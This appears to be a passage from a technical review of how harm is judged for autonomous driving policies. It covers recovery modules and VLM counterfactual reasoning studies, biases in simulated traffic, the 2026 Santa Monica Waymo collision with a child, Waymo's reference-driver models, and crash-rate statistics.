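Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) found in *CRRL* that learned policies in CARLA could spend up to 70% of an episode immobilised. Their recovery module takes over when the car collides, leaves the road, or has barely moved for 50 steps. A nearly stationary car has six possible recovery actions, three of which involve reversing.

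A Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, uses driving logs to estimate the chance of a collision after each action. If the collision probability is 0.72 for reversing to the left and 0.35 for reversing straight back, the module reverses the vehicle straight back. During training, the policy also receives a bonus for low-risk actions while it recovers.

The experiment compared four combinations in three road layouts, with 20 episodes of each:

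| Combination | Policy | Recovery actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | None |
| B | Original | Tried in a fixed order |
| C | Trained with recovery and the risk bonus | Tried in a fixed order |
| D | Trained with recovery and the risk bonus | Chosen by estimated risk |

Adding recovery to the original policy lowered its reward in every layout. The policy had never learned what to do after an intervention, so the policy and the recovery interfered with each other. The new training significantly improved reward, distance and speed, and 9 of 20 roundabout episodes needed no recovery. Fatima and colleagues treat a higher collision rate as a drawback of driving with recovery, so the gains in progress do not show that driving became safer.

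The design does not isolate the effect of the causal model. The policy in C had up to 2,000 more training episodes than the one in B, and it practised with the recovery module throughout. It might have improved as much without the risk bonus. Testing this would require a fifth combination, with the same extra training and no bonus.

The risk estimates are also weaker than counterfactuals because they are conditional probabilities estimated from logs. If cars in the logs reversed mainly when they were already in danger, reversing would look more dangerous than it is.

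### Asking a language model what would have happened

Some driving systems use vision-language models, which take in video and produce text. Developers have trained these models to write counterfactual reasoning before choosing an action, hoping this will help them understand causes better. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this approach on accident videos. They trained two versions of each of five small models. Both versions stated whether an accident had occurred, described the scene and chose to stop, slow down or keep going. One version also wrote counterfactual reasoning before choosing.

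The table gives the percentage of accident and accident-free videos that each model classified correctly, first without counterfactual reasoning and then with it. Guessing would average 50%.

| Model | Accident videos | Accident-free videos | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 47.5 → 60.3 | 64.4 → 50.6 | 56.0 → 55.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | 38.8 → 54.3 | 74.1 → 66.1 | 56.5 → 60.2 |
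| InternVL2.5-1B | 53.1 → 56.1 | 65.9 → 63.2 | 59.5 → 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 49.4 → 32.6 | 55.2 → 54.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 47.9 → 72.3 | 53.3 → 28.7 | 50.6 → 50.5 |

All five models reported accidents more often, but only InternVL2-2B became clearly better at telling the two kinds of video apart. Their driving decisions also became more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in cases that called for stopping, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% in cases that called for keeping speed. Averaged over the three decisions, accuracy rose by about three percentage points in three models, hardly changed in one and fell by three points in the other.

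The shift towards stopping persisted after reinforcement learning. Oh and Lee also found no meaningful change in which parts of the video the models attended to. Hiding an object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden.

These results are a good reason not to treat a model's written explanation as evidence for or against harm. The models wrote about alternatives without running them, so the results are not evidence against replaying a crash in a simulator.

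### Which tests measure harm

Only one of these methods compares the tested policy with a fixed default.

| Work | What it compares or estimates | Harm relative to a default? |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Knoll | The policy's collisions when other vehicles behave differently | No, collisions only |
| Jing and colleagues | Collisions after one other driver stops being careful | No, collisions only |
| Xiao and colleagues | The policy's crash and a reference driver's response to the same attacker | Yes, but only as yes or no |
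| Chen and colleagues | Each candidate path and the average candidate | No, the standard changes with the candidates |
| Fatima and colleagues | Estimated collision risks of recovery actions | No, collision risk only |
| Oh and Lee | Decisions with and without written reasoning | No, accuracy only |

The yes-or-no label misses harm when both drivers crash. If the reference driver would have hit the other car at 3 metres per second and the tested policy hits it at 15, the label is still "unpreventable". Recording both impact speeds would capture the difference, much as Vaskov and colleagues' harm score did for the tractor-trailer. A developer could also use the scenes from CounterScene to test for harm by running a default policy in each one.

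### When simulated traffic misleads

All of these simulations depend on how the other vehicles behave, and errors in that behavior can overstate or understate the danger. If the tested car brakes hard in a replay, a car behind it that follows a fixed path will drive into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. This makes braking look more dangerous than it is. Hart and Knoll's replaced vehicles also could not react, which could have made their check reject the learned policy too often.

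By contrast, fixing an attacker's path can make crashes look more preventable than they are. In CARS, the attacker learned to pursue the tested car, but in the replay it follows its old path even after the reference driver slows down. An attacker that could react might have slowed down too and hit the car anyway. The finding that 88.7% of crashes were preventable therefore applies to attackers that do not react.

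Simulated traffic can also be too cooperative. In CRAFT's two-second simulations, other vehicles briefly continue as they were and then brake, whatever the tested car does. Suppose the tested car merges 12 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 5 metres per second faster. If the other driver does not react, they collide after 2.4 seconds. The simulation ends before then, and the other car has already begun to brake, so the merge looks safe. A policy trained only in such traffic could learn to force its way in.

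Learned traffic models react, but a small average distance from the recording is weak evidence that they react realistically. Jing and colleagues average this distance over all the vehicles in a scene, so it can be low even when one of 20 vehicles behaves absurdly, if the other 19 stay close to their recorded paths. Reporting the altered vehicle's acceleration and steering separately, as Xiao and colleagues do for their attacker, would show such behavior.

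A developer can find the crashes most sensitive to these assumptions by replaying each crash twice under the default policy, once with the other vehicles following their recorded paths and once with them reacting. If the policy avoids the crash in only one replay, the label depends on what the other drivers would have done, and the developer should report the crash as undecided.

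## Judging harm in real crashes

A crash on a public road can't be rerun, so to judge whether a car did harm, an investigator has to model what a different driver would have done in its place. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, published such a comparison after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026.

### The Santa Monica collision

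*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator. The car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was empty. It turned left at a stop sign and drove north at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

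According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph has about 5.4 times the energy of one at 6 mph, or (14/6)². The NTSB confirms the 17 mph starting speed and the braking but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo.

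The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also covers speed limits and what the car did after the impact. The agency later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits.

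In early September 2026, the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. The local news site Santa Monica Next reported in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the board had cleared the car of reckless behaviour, but the board's published findings contain no such conclusion.

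It is also unclear whether the car was speeding shortly before the crash. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier, and the NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. The later speed does not settle the question, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph within 9 metres by accelerating gently, at 0.7 metres per second squared.

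### What Waymo's comparison holds fixed

Waymo's claim has the same parts as a harm calculation, with an attentive human driver as the default and impact speed as the measure. Waymo says only that the driver would have been "in this same situation", which presumably means that the girl's movements, the position of the SUV, the dry road and the approach speed of 17 mph are all held fixed. The comparison would then start when the girl begins to emerge. On these terms, the car did no harm, because it hit her at 6 mph and the human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. Its benefit was the 8 mph difference.

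The whole difference in impact speed may come from the car braking a fraction of a second earlier. Suppose the car and the model driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared and reach the girl at the same point. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2. The car therefore started braking 2 metres earlier, which is about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph. If a real attentive driver had reacted 0.2 seconds sooner than the model driver, the impact speed would have been about 9 mph instead of 14. A driver who reacted 0.2 seconds later than the model driver would not have braked before the impact.

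Waymo published a single figure for the Santa Monica crash, though a range of impact speeds would have followed its own earlier advice. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. In it, the company warned that such simulations "cannot definitively predict exactly what would have occurred" and suggested giving probabilities for several possible human responses.

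### If the driver had approached more slowly

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the starting moment. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he argued that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

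Koopman's default is a careful driver, but Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, used one closer to a typical driver. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, he pointed out that many people exceed the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl harder.

The table shows how much the approach speed matters if the human driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The girl appears 8.8 metres ahead, the distance at which a driver approaching at 17 mph would hit her at Waymo's figure of 14 mph. Harm is again the extra impact speed, and the Waymo car's impact speed is taken as 6 mph.

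| Human driver's approach speed (mph) | Human driver's impact speed (mph) | Harm by the Waymo car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 17 | 14 | 0 |
| 16 | 11 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 (stops in time) | 6 |

A human driver would have done better than the Waymo car by approaching at less than about 14.6 mph. With reaction times from 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, this threshold falls between 14 and 15 mph, only 2 or 3 mph below the Waymo car's approach speed.

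The Waymo car would have needed an even smaller change. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car hit the girl at 6 mph, so it still had 6² = 36 left to remove. Approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 would have lowered the initial square by 17² − 15² = 64, so the car would have stopped before reaching her even if it had started braking at the same place. Compared with approaching at 15 mph, the car did 6 mph of harm.

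In all these figures, the slower car is in the same place as the real car when the girl appears. If the comparison instead starts ten seconds earlier and she runs out at the same time, a driver at 13 mph is about 18 metres further back and she may cross safely. But a driver at 25 mph is 36 metres further on and has already passed her, so by this comparison speeding would have prevented the crash. To separate the effect of caution from lucky timing, an investigator should repeat the comparison for many moments at which a child might run out. A harm constraint with a long horizon has the same weakness, and luck does not average out because the constraint counts cases where the default was lucky as harm and ignores cases where it was unlucky.

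Waymo does not appear to have answered Koopman directly. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a new model, Reference Driver (ReD), and said the model can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. The announcement did not mention Koopman or Santa Monica.

### Waymo's earlier response-time model

The 14 mph figure probably came from an older model, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo attributed the figure to "our peer-reviewed model", and in KQED's copy of the statement those words link to a 2022 Waymo post.

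Crash analysts traditionally used standard reaction times, such as 0.7 seconds for an expected event and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), Engström, Liu and colleagues object that real response times depend on how a situation develops, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring. If a car ahead slows gently and then brakes hard, the driver could be responding to either event.

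They solve this by measuring response time from when the driver first receives surprising evidence, which is evidence that conflicts with what the driver expected. The driver accumulates this evidence until it is strong enough to trigger a response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes surprise as a violation of expectations about something outside the car, such as another road user's behaviour. A conflict that escalates quickly provides evidence faster, so the modelled driver responds sooner.

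The driver's assumed expectations therefore matter. A driver who expects children to run out near a school is less surprised when one does, but may also have slowed down already. A model that predicts only the response time leaves out the earlier decision to slow down.

### The 2026 reference driver

Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology describe the newer model in *Nature Communications*. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulate the whole response, including whether the driver brakes or swerves. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to make their observations match what they expect and prefer. Every 0.2 seconds, the simulated driver goes through four steps:

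1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. It cannot detect very slow growth.
2. It predicts 75 possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic rules. Once the vehicle has broken a rule, the driver stops relying on that rule.
3. It checks how well its current plan meets its preferences, such as keeping its speed, staying in its lane and avoiding a collision. Any shortfall counts as surprise and adds to a running total.
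4. If the total reaches a threshold, it searches for a new plan, testing 100 candidates in each of ten rounds. Otherwise, it continues with the old one.

In one simulation, the driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a response time of 1.4 seconds.

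Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Human data | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | A meta-analysis of response times, and braking records from two real-world datasets | 896 |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 responses to each of three versions in a British driving simulator | 64 per version |
| A car turns right into the driver's path without yielding | 26 responses to each of two versions in a Canadian driving simulator | 96 per version |

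They adjusted 13 of the model's settings by hand to fit the first two conflicts and left them unchanged for the third, which makes the third the best test. In that conflict, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the human drivers, the model avoided most crashes when the turning car started from a stop but often crashed when that car kept moving.

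The model matched human drivers less closely in other respects. When an oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its response times also varied less, probably because every simulation used the same settings, while real drivers differ.

An error of 0.2 seconds is small for a model of human behaviour, but it is most of the 0.26-second lead estimated for the Santa Monica car. A model this accurate can support claims about averages over many conflicts, but it cannot estimate one driver's impact speed to within a few miles per hour.

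The model has other limits that matter for a child running out from behind an SUV. All three tests involved a single other car that never reacted. Schumann and colleagues say further work on perception is needed for a pedestrian moving into the street and for several road users hidden behind obstacles. They also set the driver's preferred speed to the driver's speed at the start of the simulation. With that setting, a driver who started a simulation of Santa Monica at 17 mph would prefer to keep going at 17. The tests therefore do not support using the model to answer Koopman's objection, although an earlier version of the model simulated driving past obstacles that block the view.

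### An accurate model can be a lenient standard

Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, but Schumann and colleagues designed the model to reproduce human behaviour, including failures. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car conflict, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of simulations. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

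If the standard model were the default in a harm calculation, a car that crashed in that conflict would usually be judged to have done no harm. The model with more planning would be a stricter default, though it describes people less accurately. Removing the gradual build-up of surprise had the same effect. The simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided every crash with the moving car that turned into its path, so it matched the human drivers less well.

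A regulator using such a model should therefore decide which human limits to excuse. An automated car doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals, but uncertainty about where an oncoming car will go affects any driver, human or automated. Regulators made another choice for the careful driver in UN Regulation 157, setting that driver's reaction time and braking directly.

Four of the seven researchers who wrote the *Nature Communications* paper work at Waymo, which uses ReD to assess its own cars. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test the model on conflicts that Waymo did not choose.

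### Reconstructed fatal crashes

A set of crashes chosen in advance is better evidence than one crash that a company selects for comment. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They simulated 16 conflicts that another road user had started, first with Waymo's system and then with the NIEON model as the driver who had to respond.

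| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The NIEON model also made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's system had a lower risk of serious injury than the model in every simulated event. That consistency is stronger evidence of the system's advantage than the two-case difference in prevented collisions. The remaining injury risk was 7% of the original with Waymo's system and 16% with the model.

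No human driver is always attentive, so NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect. But the results do not mean that Waymo's system would prevent 75% of fatal crashes. The sample contains only conflicts that ended in a death, and some of them ended that way by chance, so even an ordinary driver would probably avoid some of these crashes on a second attempt. Comparing the system with the NIEON model is fairer, because both faced the same conflicts.

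Scanlon and colleagues distinguish two ways of preventing a crash. Conflict avoidance means staying out of a dangerous situation, for example by slowing down near a school. Collision avoidance means responding well once the danger has arisen. Their study measures collision avoidance, as does Waymo's figure of 14 mph in the dispute over Santa Monica. Koopman's objection is about conflict avoidance, so a better response-time model could not address it.

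### What crash rates add

Crash rates per mile reflect both kinds of avoidance. If a car slows down near schools and so never has to make an emergency stop, its crash rate falls, but there is no crash to reconstruct. A fair comparison with human drivers still requires similar roads and conditions.

A comparison must also count crashes the same way for Waymo and human drivers. Of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported to regulators, 43% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate a comparable human rate for such minor impacts with high certainty. Counting them only for Waymo would make its cars look worse than they are.

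Comparing crash rates also requires many miles of driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cites company figures for 2024 of 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, about 39 million in total. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 80 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would have a 61% chance of driving 39 million miles without one. The fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

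The numbers for children are even smaller. KQED reported that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. Two events are consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 over the same mileage, a thirtyfold range. Outsiders can calculate even less for most other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures, and the IIHS notes that no national rule requires them to.

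| Question | Reconstruction of one crash | Crash rate per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Could a given driver have avoided this crash? | Yes, if the model of that driver is accurate | No |
| Does the fleet crash less often than people do? | No | Yes, with enough miles and a fair comparison |
| Does cautious driving prevent emergencies? | Only if the comparison starts early enough | Yes, but the rate does not show which habit helped |
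| Does the fleet cause crashes that people would have avoided? | Yes, for the crash in question | Only within limits |

The last row reflects the bounds on harm calculated earlier, because we cannot tell from crash rates alone how many of a safer fleet's crashes a human driver would have avoided. Finding out requires reconstructing the fleet's own crashes, including those the company is reluctant to discuss.

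### Tests on physical vehicles

Nobody appears to have published a test of a physical vehicle whose driving policy was trained with a counterfactual harm constraint. Vaskov and colleagues used only a simulated rover and tractor-trailer, and Li and colleagues worked with simulated decisions and synthetic patients.

Waymo's studies do not fill this gap. They compare a finished driving system with a model of a human driver, and the comparison would work the same way however Waymo had trained the system. Good results are evidence that Waymo's cars are safe, but they don't show whether a harm constraint improves training.

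In a first physical test, a small vehicle on a closed track could approach a soft dummy that a machine moves into its path at a set moment. A separate emergency brake and a person with a stop button would limit the damage. The researchers would alternate between the learned policy and the default, keeping the speed, the surface and the dummy's timing the same.

Such a test could measure harm without a causal model if the researchers chose conditions in which the default always stops in time. The default would then have avoided every collision that occurred under the learned policy, so the collision rate would equal the harm rate. If the learned policy completed 60 runs without a collision, its harm rate in those conditions would be below 5%, with 95% confidence. Results would be harder to interpret in conditions where the default also crashes, because the noise differs between physical runs.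 The researchers would have to measure the friction on each run and replay the default in a simulator, after checking the simulated stopping distances against those on the track.
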